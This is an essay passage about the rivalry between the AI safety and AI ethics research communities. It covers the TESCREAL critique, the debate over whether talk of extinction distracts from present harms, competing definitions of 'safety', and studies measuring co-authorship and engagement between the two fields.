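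Gebru puts "AI safety" in quotation marks, which denies the name to the people who use it. Thomas Gieryn would call this expulsion. The timing also fits his theory, because a scandal had just made the public receptive, though the scandal better explains why an editor would want the article that month than why Gebru held the opinion. She had already lost a good job over a related objection, which is some evidence that she meant it. She also had little power to expel anyone. She had no say over grants or jobs in AI safety and could only try to persuade the public, whereas a medical school and a scientific association supported the opponents of the phrenologist George Combe.

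Some people in AI safety feel that the hostility runs one way. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) found that fewer than one paper in a hundred tries to discredit the other field, and most of those come from AI ethics. People in AI ethics might answer that AI safety doesn't need to attack its critics because, with rich donors and friends at the leading companies, it can ignore them. Bristow and colleagues list this among AI ethics' grievances, along with the complaint that companies punished people for raising algorithmic harms and later spent heavily on preventing extinction.

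### The TESCREAL acronym

According to Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, was editing a series on modern eugenics when they and Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL. It stands for transhumanism (enhancing people with technology), extropianism and cosmism (which both look forward to settling space and creating new kinds of minds), singularitarianism (the expectation of superhuman AI fairly soon), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Investigating these ideas became one of DAIR's two main lines of work. The other, according to TIME, concerns the badly paid workers AI companies depend on.

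Gebru and Torres published the full argument in 2024, in the same special issue of *First Monday* as Ahmed and her colleagues' study of how people enter AI safety. According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres wanted to know why so many people in AI came to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do whatever a person can.

Gebru and Torres begin their account with the eugenicists of the early twentieth century, who wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises how they distinguish this first wave from a second, which relies on newer technology. Julian Huxley, a biologist who later became president of the British Eugenics Society, popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957. An organised transhumanist movement followed in the late 1980s. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky both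 took part in the extropians' email list in the 1990s, and people in their circles went on to develop rationalism and longtermism.

Gebru and Torres conclude that the values behind the pursuit of AGI are rooted in eugenics, and that the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread among the people pursuing it. They argue that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, and that their builders use the language of "safety" to evade accountability. In Gieryn's terms, Gebru and Torres accuse the AGI companies of protecting their autonomy, and are themselves trying to expel those companies from respectable science.

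An idea with disreputable origins can still be true. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistics of correlation, which AI ethics researchers use to detect bias. So the history matters mainly if the old attitudes survive. There is some evidence that they did in places. In 2023 Bostrom apologised for a racist email he had sent to the extropians' list in the 1990s. But an old email that its author has repudiated can't show how common such attitudes are among thousands of people today, and nobody seems to have surveyed AGI researchers about them.

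Gebru and Torres's practical advice is stronger than their historical argument. They urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, because engineers can write safety protocols for those. A hospital can test a program that looks for tumours on scans against a clear standard, but nobody can list all the conditions under which people will use a system meant to do everything. This reasoning doesn't depend on their history of Huxley and Galton. Max Tegmark, whom the acronym TESCREAL would presumably cover, also wants companies to build controllable tools instead of AGI.

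#### An identity given by critics

Gebru and Torres coined the word "TESCREAList", which hardly anyone had used to describe themselves. The best-known person to adopt it, the investor Marc Andreessen, seems to have put it in his Twitter profile out of defiance. The acronym groups people who give a tenth of their salary for malaria nets with people who hope to upload their minds to computers. Globaia, which publishes a guide to the paper, warns that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all the views, and that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies. Bristow and colleagues add that the critics themselves say they are unsure how many AI developers endorse the ideas.

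One defence of the acronym TESCREAL is that critics need some name for the people it describes. Many rationalists avoid the word "rationalist" and many effective altruists call themselves only "adjacent", so critics can't wait for them to agree on one. People can also share assumptions without noticing, as Brennan grants in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and Andreessen thinks delay will cause deaths, but both assume that human minds aren't unique and that AI will largely determine the future. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared assumptions become obvious when one of them has to explain elections to a medieval peasant.

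Brennan objects that Torres turns these shared premises into a single creed and then treats anyone who accepts one part as accepting the rest. Torres also emphasizes unpleasant thought experiments, such as whether a tiny cut in the risk of extinction could outweigh many certain deaths. Brennan replies that moral philosophers of every school invent such cases and that effective altruists seldom act on them. Effective altruists call this "getting off the crazy train", and Brennan admits that they find it hard to justify where they stop. This is a bigger concession than it looks, because Torres worries that someone will follow such reasoning too far.

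Brennan says at one point that the real disagreement is about facts. Toby Ord puts the chance that climate change causes extinction at one in a thousand, so a longtermist who thought AI harmless would worry about the climate far more than most people do. Brennan later concludes in the same essay that the disagreement is "entirely and exclusively about what the utopia ought to look like." The two explanations can't both be complete, and Torres and Yudkowsky seem to disagree less about the facts than one might expect. Torres has written that continued technological progress will almost certainly end in a global catastrophe, and supports a moratorium on AI research. The two would probably vote the same way on a ban next year but disagree bitterly about what should follow it, because Yudkowsky hopes people will eventually build superhuman minds and Torres would like an end to economic growth.

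For other people in AI ethics, disagreement about the facts matters more. Bristow and colleagues think one root of the conflict is that most people in AI ethics consider uncontrollable AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future, whereas people in AI safety expect it if development continues. The two groups also differ in their values, since people in AI safety mostly want to protect the greatest number, including future generations, while people in AI ethics give priority to those who are already badly off. Someone who gives priority to the badly off and thinks uncontrollable AI is unlikely would object to AI safety's priorities regardless of any connection to Huxley.

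Bristow and colleagues suggest that critics can reject the ideology of AGI as humanity's destiny without dismissing the whole field of AI safety. They borrow John Rawls's distinction between a concept, such as justice, and the various conceptions of it that people hold. In their terms, AI safety is a concept and the ideology is one conception of it, so critics can propose another.

Torres's more recent attacks concern conduct as much as ideas. In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) calls effective altruism "a dangerous cult" and Anthropic "basically an EA organization". Torres's evidence includes the manor house near Oxford that Effective Ventures bought for conferences while its leaders were telling the public how modestly they lived. Readers can agree with this complaint whether or not they think AI might kill everyone.

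### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* told readers to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 essay, disagrees with them. The House of Lords has also warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. That article criticises both sides on behalf of poorer countries. It accuses wealthy people of "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering", but also says the usual lists of immediate harms don't describe life in the global South very well.

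The argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is hard to test when stated loosely. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks it into causal steps and questions each one. One step is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, but the success of ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear. Another is that such talk makes technology executives prominent in debates about regulation. Executives who lobby for self-regulation may well distract from present harms, but that doesn't show that talk of extinction made them prominent. Even if all this happened, proponents of the argument would still have to show that work on present harms suffered.

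Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risk makes the public less concerned about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines and opening lines about existential threats, another read about immediate harms, and a third read about AI's benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

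Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how significant they would be. The headlines about existential threats raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction argument were right about individuals, the same headlines should have lowered the ratings of immediate harms.

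| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | p-value, adjusted for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
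| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven effects supports the distraction argument. It fell just short of statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third experiment. If anything, reading about extinction made people slightly more worried about AI in general. Participants also considered immediate harms much more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

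Hoes and Gilardi's results are good evidence against a simple version of the argument, in which frightened readers forget about bias and job losses. But people can rate two dangers equally high, whereas a minister with limited time has to choose between them. They also collected rankings, which would come closer to that choice, but their main results are all ratings. The ratings are a bit odd, because participants thought existential and immediate risks would have about equal impact if they happened. Five headlines are also little exposure compared with a year of news.

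*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention, which is what most critics care about. The evidence on these is mixed. Tech Policy Press points out that President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023 when fears of extinction were prominent, covered civil rights and workers as well as biological weapons. Whether the two fields compete for philanthropy depends on the donor. Money that Dustin Moskovitz didn't spend on AI safety would more likely have bought malaria nets than an audit of hiring software. Journalists' and legislators' time is scarcer, and the two fields probably do compete for it.

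The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has called the argument "a thinly-disguised fight over group status", and Gieryn might say something similar. But a community that gains from talk of extinction also has a motive to dismiss complaints about it. Bristow and colleagues point out that, whether or not the danger is real, such talk helps companies by making their products sound powerful and letting them call for rules on future systems while escaping rules on present ones. Some people in AI ethics would be satisfied if AI safety researchers acknowledged this. The researchers would concede little by doing so, since a warning can be true and still benefit these companies.

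### Whether AI ethics is too vague to build

AI safety researchers complain in turn that ethicists give engineers principles that nobody can build into a system. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mention people who dismiss AI ethics as concerned with "non-technical" problems. The complaint is fair for some guidelines. A 2023 review, *Worldwide AI ethics*, covers 200 sets of guidelines and recommendations, and an engineer who reads in one of them that AI should be fair still doesn't know what to change in the system.

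But researchers in the field have worked out quite precisely why "be fair" is not enough. ProPublica examined a program that labels some defendants as likely to reoffend. Suppose a program of this kind seems fair because, in each of two groups, 80% of the people it labels reoffend and it catches 80% of those who reoffend. Suppose also that 50 out of 100 people reoffend in the first group and 20 out of 100 in the second.

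- In the first group the program labels 50 people, 10 of them wrongly. Those 10 are 20% of the 50 people who stay out of trouble.
- In the second group it labels 20 people, 4 of them wrongly. Those 4 are 5% of the 80 who stay out of trouble.

An innocent person in the first group is therefore four times as likely to get the label. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that when groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect program can make all three percentages equal. Somebody has to decide which kind of unfairness to accept, and I see no obvious reason for that to be the engineer.

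AI ethics researchers have also produced tools that engineers use. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list datasheets that record where training data came from, model cards that record how well a model works and for whom, and methods for detecting bias. Gebru helped write the papers that introduced datasheets and model cards. AI companies now report tests for dangerous abilities in "system cards", which are closely related to model cards. Some other recommendations, such as calls for the police to stop using facial recognition altogether, aren't meant for engineers.

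"Alignment" is about as vague as "fairness" until someone specifies what a system should align with. Bristow and colleagues list goals, interests, preferences and values among the candidates, and these can conflict even within one person.

The word "non-technical" looks like an attempt at expulsion, and it resembles John Tyndall's habit of describing science differently depending on the rival. People in AI safety can present themselves as engineers when compared with ethicists, but when the rivals were ordinary computer scientists, Holden Karnofsky denied that any academic field had the relevant expertise. The parallel is loose because these are different speakers in different years. The complaint can also be sincere, since someone who expects uncontrollable AI within ten years will be impatient with any proposal that doesn't lead to a working safeguard by then.

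### What "safety" should include

The two communities also disagree about what "safety" means. The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) counts protection from discrimination as part of it. SB 1047, a bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, was mainly about mass casualties and huge financial losses. A model could be safe by one definition and dangerous by the other. Tech Policy Press calls safety a "boundary object", a sociologists' term for something that several groups can work on together without agreeing exactly what it is. Despite the name, this is almost the opposite of boundary work. Kamala Harris, then vice-president, made use of the term's loose meaning during Britain's AI safety summit in 2023. She asked rhetorically whether a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes faces something existential "for her".

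Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue for a broad definition of AI safety that covers all work to reduce harm from AI, though they don't claim that people already use the term this way. They compare it with two narrower definitions, asking which would best explain what existing safety research has in common and do most to reduce harm.

One narrower definition limits the field to catastrophes from future systems. This excludes most work on bias, privacy and misinformation. On a strict reading, it also excludes much of what safety researchers do, since they run experiments on present models. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that a language model produces hate speech for the same reason it produces bomb-making instructions, because both were in its training text. They also describe how the narrow definition keeps some researchers out. Two teams could run the same experiment, but only the team already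 worried about future catastrophe would think to present it as helping to prevent one, so only that team's paper would count as safety research.

The other narrower definition treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, like the study of why bridges and reactors fail. It would exclude theoretical arguments about whether AI systems would seek power, and therefore Bostrom as well as many ethicists.

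Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument about reducing harm is weaker than their argument about explanation. They imagine one research community that ranks every project by how much harm it would prevent, and another that considers only catastrophes. The first can't do worse, because it can choose every project the second would. But real communities don't rank projects so neatly, and specialists, such as cancer researchers, often achieve more by ignoring most of the world's problems. A person who thinks extinction is likely and neglected would fear that a broad field would drift towards harms that are easier to measure. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that work on catastrophe would still get priority if it deserved it, but they suspect it doesn't, so the disagreement is again about how dangerous AI is.

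A broader definition of AI safety is a form of expansion, since it claims work that another field already does. Ethicists might welcome it, because it would entitle them to apply for safety grants and sit on safety panels. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want funders, conferences and AI companies to stop separating the two kinds of work. But some ethicists could find their subject treated as a branch of AI safety. Even the broader definition leaves out some of what they study. A person may have a right to know why a bank's program refused her a loan, even if the explanation prevents no further harm. Questions about who has the right to govern with AI, or what justice requires after an injury, aren't only about harm either.

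### Attempts to join the two fields

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which Stuart Russell helped to found, has held an annual conference since 2025. Roytburg and Miller addressed *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) to its members. They think AI safety and AI ethics should share venues and research programmes because there is a measurable gap in collaboration between the two fields.

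The best recent evidence on what such people think comes from the conference's 2026 meeting. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers, mostly recruited through IASEAI, and interviewed 17 of them. They grouped the researchers by type of work (technical, sociotechnical, governance or normative) because many don't fit into "safety" or "ethics". Of the 93, 77 said they worked in more than one area.

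Respondents rated four dangers, including biased decisions, the loss of human skills and human extinction. Technical and sociotechnical researchers closely agreed about how serious these dangers were but differed more over how to study them. Technical researchers valued experiments and interviews with people less, and collaborated less with other disciplines. One interviewee estimated that a computational paper costs under a thousand dollars, while another had lost the funding for a study of people that would have cost about $300,000. Prestige also influenced the choice of methods. A woman in a theoretical research group avoided studies of people because she feared colleagues would see them as "'woman' research".

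So at least some of the division comes from training, budgets and snobbery about methods, which neither the eugenics argument nor the distraction argument addresses. But Bo and colleagues mostly reached people willing to attend a conference with both "safety" and "ethics" in its title, and anyone who thinks the other side is a cult probably stayed away. The interviewees probably also favoured research with human subjects already.

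Even these interviewees found the conference lopsided. One said that "the safety groups have money and presence", and another that the attempts to bring the fields together "didn't quite work this year". An invitation to join a larger group's meeting can feel much like being absorbed by it, and on Gieryn's theory we would expect the poorer field to guard its independence. The second interviewee was cautious for a less territorial reason. They thought the fields shouldn't have to flatten their differences in order to talk.

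Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who are among the few to describe this dispute as boundary work, think confrontation can be useful when it reveals whose evidence counts and who bears the burden. They doubt that the communities or their philosophies need to merge, and would start with problems they share. For example, methods for reducing toxic speech in language models have sometimes made the models more biased against marginalised groups. A safety researcher who wants to reduce toxic output and an ethicist who wants to reduce this bias could work on the problem together even if they disagree completely about extinction risk.

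## Measurements of the gap between safety and ethics research

Public quarrels show how some of the best-known people in AI safety and AI ethics regard each other, but most researchers in the two fields have never attacked anyone in print. Two studies use large collections of papers to find out how the rest behave. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller analyzed who writes papers with whom, while Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh examined how often researchers in each field discuss the other, and with what attitude.

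### Who writes papers with whom

For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller gathered 102,329 papers from the 2020 to 2025 proceedings of twelve conferences. Nine cover artificial intelligence or language processing generally. The other three are FAccT and AIES, which focus on ethics, and SaTML, a small conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning.

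The researchers searched for papers using 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking" and "power-seeking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias" and "predictive policing". In a test on 225 papers they had sorted by hand, the terms matched 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but also many irrelevant ones. They therefore had a language model read the titles and abstracts and discard papers whose main subject was neither safety nor ethics. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions; one agreed with 109 and the other with 113.

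Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by dividing the number of safety terms it matched by the number of all terms it matched. A paper with three safety terms and one ethics term scores 0.75. They call a paper pure safety if it scores 1, pure ethics if it scores 0 and mixed if it scores anything in between. They found 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and 609 mixed papers. Roytburg and Miller scored authors the same way, using all of an author's papers, so someone who has written one pure safety paper and one pure ethics paper counts as mixed.

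They then drew a network linking authors who had written a paper together, leaving out everyone with only one paper in the collection. This removed more than three-quarters of the authors and left 4,564. Their main measure is homophily, the share of links that join members of the same group. It was 73.5% for safety authors, 68.2% for ethics authors and 83.1% overall.

The overall figure is higher than the two group figures because a tie between a safety author and an ethics author counts against both groups when each is measured separately, but only once in the total. The overall figure is therefore not an average of the other two. Roytburg and Miller don't report the number of ties, but an invented network of 1,568 ties reproduces all three percentages.

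| Tie between | Ties that reproduce the figures | Ties expected at random |
|---|---|---|
| Two safety authors | 735 | 480 |
| A safety author and an ethics author | 265 | 775 |
| Two ethics authors | 568 | 313 |

The calculations for the invented network are:

- **Safety:** 735 ÷ (735 + 265) = 73.5%
- **Ethics:** 568 ÷ (568 + 265) = 68.2%
- **Overall:** (735 + 568) ÷ 1,568 = 83.1%

The last column of the table shows what would happen if people picked co-authors without regard to field. Each tie has two ends, so there are 3,136 ends. Safety authors hold 1,735 of them (2 × 735 + 265), or 55.3%, and ethics authors hold the other 44.7%. Two ends picked at random would both belong to safety authors 30.6% of the time (0.553 × 0.553) and both to ethics authors 20.0% of the time. So about 51% of ties would stay within a group by chance, compared with the 83.1% that Roytburg and Miller found. Authors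 with pure labels wrote with the other side about a third as often as they would have at random.

Roytburg and Miller made this comparison with two kinds of artificial network, or null model, and generated 1,000 of each. In the first, they kept every tie and randomly reassigned the safety and ethics labels. In the second, they kept each author's number of ties but reconnected the ties at random. The real network had clearly more homophily than either kind, so chance and the productivity of a few authors can't explain the result.

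### The authors in the middle

Roytburg and Miller almost certainly left out every tie to a mixed author, because the three percentages are consistent with each other only if they did. By their definition of homophily, including even a few such ties would pull the overall figure below 83.1%. They also drew a second network, which joins papers that share an author, and its three figures (46.5%, 61.6% and 71.2%) are consistent in the same way.

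The 83.1% covers only collaborations among authors whose papers never matched a term from the other list, though Roytburg and Miller describe it as more than four out of five collaborations. It leaves out the 2,328 mixed authors, who made up 51% of the 4,564 authors in the network.

People who publish more have more chances to match both lists, so "pure" authors, who match only one, probably write fewer papers than the rest. If people chose co-authors without regard to these labels, only about a quarter of all co-authorship ties would join two pure authors.

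A rough calculation helps to interpret the 51%. About 45% of the papers were pure safety, 46% were pure ethics and 9% were mixed. If nobody crossed between the fields, an author with two papers could count as mixed only by writing a mixed paper, and about 18% of such authors would. If authors chose their subjects at random, about 59% would be mixed. Both percentages rise with the number of papers per author, but authors who never crossed would need about seven papers each before half of them counted as mixed. A good many authors have therefore probably worked in both fields.

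Some of these researchers may be classified as mixed only because of the word lists. The safety terms include "testing" and "validation", which are common in many kinds of research, so an ethicist who mentions validating a questionnaire could be classified as partly a safety researcher. Such errors can also hide a division by placing people from both sides in the middle. The language model was instructed to name each paper's field, and comparing its answers with the keyword labels would show how common these errors are. Roytburg and Miller have released their code and data, so others could make this comparison.

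The safety label also includes work from outside the AI safety community. For example, it covers "out-of-distribution" performance, meaning how well a system performs on data unlike its training data, which many engineers study without any interest in existential risk. The collection also leaves out preprints, company reports and forum posts, where much of the community's own work appears. The 83.1% figure therefore applies to two bodies of conference research, and only roughly to the two communities that argue in public.

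### Reliance on a few connecting authors

Roytburg and Miller also measured how safety and ethics authors are connected through co-authorship. If Ana has written with Ben, and Ben with Chen, but Ana and Chen have never written together, the shortest path between Ana and Chen runs through Ben. The researchers counted how many of the shortest paths between a safety author and an ethics author ran through the people with the most co-authors.

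| Authors with the most ties | Real network | Labels shuffled | Ties reconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% (about 46 people) | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Top 5% (about 228 people) | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

They conclude that exchange between the fields is fragile because it depends on so few people. (Their summary attributes the 5% figure to papers, but their results concern authors.) The shuffled networks suggest a less dramatic reading. With the labels shuffled, the top 5% of authors still lie on 86.4% of the paths, so nearly all of the concentration comes from the shape of the network. People with very many co-authors lie on the short paths between almost any two researchers, whatever they study.

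The same problem affects their test of removing the best-connected authors. After they removed 100 people, the share of paths through the top 1% fell from 58.0% to zero, but it also fell to zero in the shuffled networks. The change in overall homophily is better evidence that connections across the divide depend on these authors. It rose from 83.1% to 85.8% after 100 removals and to 90.7% after 400, which suggests that prominent authors write across the divide more than others do.

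Within AI safety itself, the network also depends on a few people to connect it. In the LessWrong post *What holds AI safety together*, a group of social science PhD students mapped 200 AI safety papers by 1,815 authors. Fewer than 10% of the authors had more than one affiliation across the papers, but they made up over 60% of the quarter of authors who did most to connect the network. One reader objected that 200 papers was too few and that training programmes such as MATS, whose mentors come from other institutions, might explain some of the pattern. The students plan to test a larger collection and would like to compare AI safety with another field.

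Roytburg and Miller found that 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs of authors were within five steps of each other, fewer than the 21.5% they would expect with random labels. The figure was 23.6% for pairs of safety authors but only 15.0% for pairs of ethics authors, so an ethics author was slightly less likely to be within five steps of another ethics author than of a safety author. Ethics researchers seem to work in small, scattered groups, which accounts for some of their distance from everyone.

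### How researchers write about the other field

Researchers who don't write papers together can still read and respond to each other's work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for such responses in 3,555 papers. They took 1,775 ethics papers from two conferences, AIES and FAccT. No peer-reviewed conference deals exclusively with AI safety, so they took 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection and from a list of laboratories and individual researchers, and included preprints.

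They scored each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. Engagement is how directly the paper discusses the other field's positions or the tension between the fields. Integration is how far it combines the concerns of both fields. Scores of 1 or 2 count as low and 3 or 4 as high, which gives four combinations, or modes.

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
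|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.19% | 2.14% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.48% | 0.34% |

Of the 3,536 papers with full text available, 95.4% are disengaged. Coexistence means placing the other field's concerns beside one's own without discussing the disagreements. Bridging means discussing the disagreements and also looking for common ground. Confrontation is more than four times as common in ethics papers as in safety papers.

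GPT-6 Luna, an inexpensive OpenAI model, scored the papers. It received each paper's full text and a page of instructions, and had to give quotations and reasons for its scores. The instructions said that a shared topic was not enough. For example, an ethics paper about training models on human feedback, a standard alignment method, scores 1 for engagement unless it discusses the safety field's views.

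Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then scored 272 papers themselves. These were all 172 that the model had first placed in one of the three rare modes and 100 that it had labeled disengaged. They measured their agreement with the model using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, which is fairly poor. Where they differed from the model, they read its explanation and changed their own score if they found it convincing, which raised kappa to 0.68 for engagement and 0.62 for integration.

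The later figures are less reassuring than they look, because the human judges had already read the model's arguments. A model can give plausible reasons for a bad score, so a second pair of people who had not seen those reasons would provide a better test. The check also covered only 100 of the thousands of disengaged papers. Even if the model was right about all 100, it could have been wrong about up to 3% of the others, or roughly 100 papers, which is a lot compared with the 163 in the rare modes. Still, no plausible number of mistakes would change the main result that most researchers write as if the other field did not exist.

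The difference in confrontation is also fairly secure, although it is based on about 26 ethics papers and 6 safety papers. The term "radical confrontation" may exaggerate the hostility. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as an effort to discredit the other side, but their scoring picks out any paper that discusses the other field at length without combining the two fields' concerns. One of their examples is the argument that fears of losing control over AI assume abilities that deployed systems often lack, but someone could make that argument politely.

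About 40% of the safety papers refer to AI ethics at least once, while 25% of the ethics papers refer to AI safety. This doesn't fit well with the complaint that people in AI safety ignore AI ethics, though most of the references are brief. Among papers that mention the other field, 5.5% of the ethics papers are confrontational, compared with 0.9% of the safety papers. Attempts to bridge the two fields are about equally common in both groups.

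Researchers who engage with the other field most often do so over values. Between a quarter and three-eighths of the bridging and confronting papers deal with teaching models what people want, or with the moral reasoning behind it, compared with about a tenth of the disengaged papers. Authors who bridge the fields may use a safety technique to address an ethical question, such as whose values a model should follow, while those who confront the other field may deny that anyone can combine such contested values into a single target. None of the 91 bridging and confronting papers deals with making models robust against attack, compared with a fifth of the disengaged papers.

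### Specialisation, indifference and exclusion

Specialisation alone could separate the two networks. A researcher who studies how to stop a robot arm from hitting people has little reason to co-author papers with someone who studies hiring software, even if they get on well. Neither of Roytburg and Miller's null models allows for this, because in both a robustness researcher is as likely to work with an expert on discrimination law as with another robustness researcher.

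Researchers who study gender have faced a similar problem. Gender homophily in collaborations can arise because a narrow topic attracts mostly men or mostly women, or because researchers prefer to work with their own gender. *Gender-based homophily in collaborations across a heterogeneous scholarly landscape* (2019) separates the two by sorting papers from the JSTOR archive into small fields and looking for homophily within them. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025) reports no gender homophily among computer scientists, and suggests that a failure to control for network structure might explain why some earlier studies found it among men.

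The equivalent test for AI would compare people who work on the same problem. Researchers in both fields, for example, study how to explain a model's decisions and worry about badly designed benchmarks. If safety and ethics researchers still rarely wrote together on those subjects, specialisation would be a weaker explanation, and training, friendships or dislike would be more likely. It would also help to know whether collaboration fell after the dispute over the 2023 pause letter. Roytburg and Miller pooled six years of data, during which the number of papers grew quickly, from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024, so their figures can't show whether the gap is widening.

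Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a "deliberate refusal" to discuss the tensions between the fields, but their scoring can't detect a refusal because an author who has never thought about AI ethics gets the same score as one who despises it. The safety collection also includes papers that few people would expect to discuss the dispute, such as one on generating images quickly and one on controlling robots that handle objects. Conference papers are also short, and authors usually use the space for their results.

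A low rate of confrontation is also not good evidence that boundary work is rare. Thomas Gieryn found boundary work in public lectures and reports to governments, where scientists had something to gain from an outside audience. A researcher presenting at FAccT or a machine learning conference mostly addresses colleagues. Studies of research papers therefore miss many of the places where we would expect to find boundary work, such as Gebru's article in Wired and the LessWrong posts in which people in AI safety dismiss their critics.

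Co-authorship is also a poor measure of identity. In Alberto Melucci's theory, a shared sense of "we" requires active relationships, and writing a paper together is one. But people also write with a supervisor, whoever has the data, or a nearby colleague. Someone with only safety co-authors could feel no loyalty to AI safety, and someone who writes with both safety and ethics researchers could feel strongly attached to one side.

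The topics the two fields study seem to be getting closer. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the wording of titles and abstracts year by year and found the fields growing more alike, mainly because safety papers were becoming more like ethics papers. They warn that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more alike, which could account for some of the recent change.

### Comparison with other pairs of fields

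Whether 83.1% is unusually high depends on the figure for fields without a public dispute. *Author Multidisciplinarity and Disciplinary Roles in Field of Study Networks* (2022) notes that strong homophily by discipline is common in co-authorship networks. If other neighbouring fields were just as separate, the public dispute would probably explain little of the gap between safety and ethics.

Feng and Kirkley (2020), in *Mixing Patterns in Interdisciplinary Collaboration Networks*, studied 2,022 authors who research the use of AI in education. They found that 81% of collaborating pairs shared a main discipline, which is close to Roytburg and Miller's result. But most of the authors were computer scientists, and 75% of the pairs who had never worked together also shared a discipline. The excess among collaborators was therefore only 6 percentage points, compared with about 32 for safety and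 ethics.

The gap between safety and ethics looks large by this standard, but part of the difference comes from how the researchers classified people. Feng and Kirkley gave every author one main discipline, while Roytburg and Miller measured only authors with pure labels. Only 1.2% of Feng and Kirkley's authors had published in a single discipline, so excluding mixed authors would have left them with almost nobody to study. They concluded that disciplines mixed mostly within individual researchers and much less between co-authors. The same could be true of AI safety and AI ethics, given how many authors counted as mixed, and the 83.1% figure would not reflect it.

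Research on how people cope with environmental change is a closer match. *Scholarly networks on resilience, vulnerability and adaptation* (Janssen, Schoon and colleagues, 2006) examined 2,286 publications on those three ideas. Resilience researchers came mostly from ecology and mathematics and built theoretical models. Vulnerability researchers came from geography and natural hazards research and preferred case studies. Resilience researchers had few co-author or citation links to the other two groups, even though all three groups studied how societies survive shocks.

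Janssen and colleagues attribute this separation to the fields' different histories and report no feud. Only about 5% of the papers on resilience or vulnerability dealt with both, compared with the 9% of papers on AI safety or ethics that Roytburg and Miller labelled mixed. The methods differ too much for a strict comparison, since Janssen and colleagues used other search terms and checked the papers by hand. But the example shows that two groups with a common problem can become separate without anyone setting a boundary between them. Such groups can also become more connected again. Citations between the environmental fields increased from the mid-1990s, though they remained below the level that random citing would produce.

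Citations could also reveal links between AI safety and ethics research that co-authorship doesn't show. *A review on the use of complex networks in science education research* (2026) describes 204 authors split into 52 groups with no co-authors in common. Only five of the groups crossed between categories of research, but citations showed that the groups drew partly on the same earlier work. Roytburg and Miller deliberately left citations out because a citation can signal anything from admiration to contempt. That is a fair reason not to treat citations as collaboration, but without them, the study can't show whether safety and ethics researchers learn from each other.

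The most useful next step would be to apply the same methods to another pair of fields whose researchers share problems but publish separately, such as computer security and software engineering. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have published their scoring instructions, which other researchers could adapt. If 95% of papers in those fields were also disengaged, the figure for AI would mostly reflect how researchers write papers. A much lower share would mean that the lack of engagement between safety and ethics needs another explanation.
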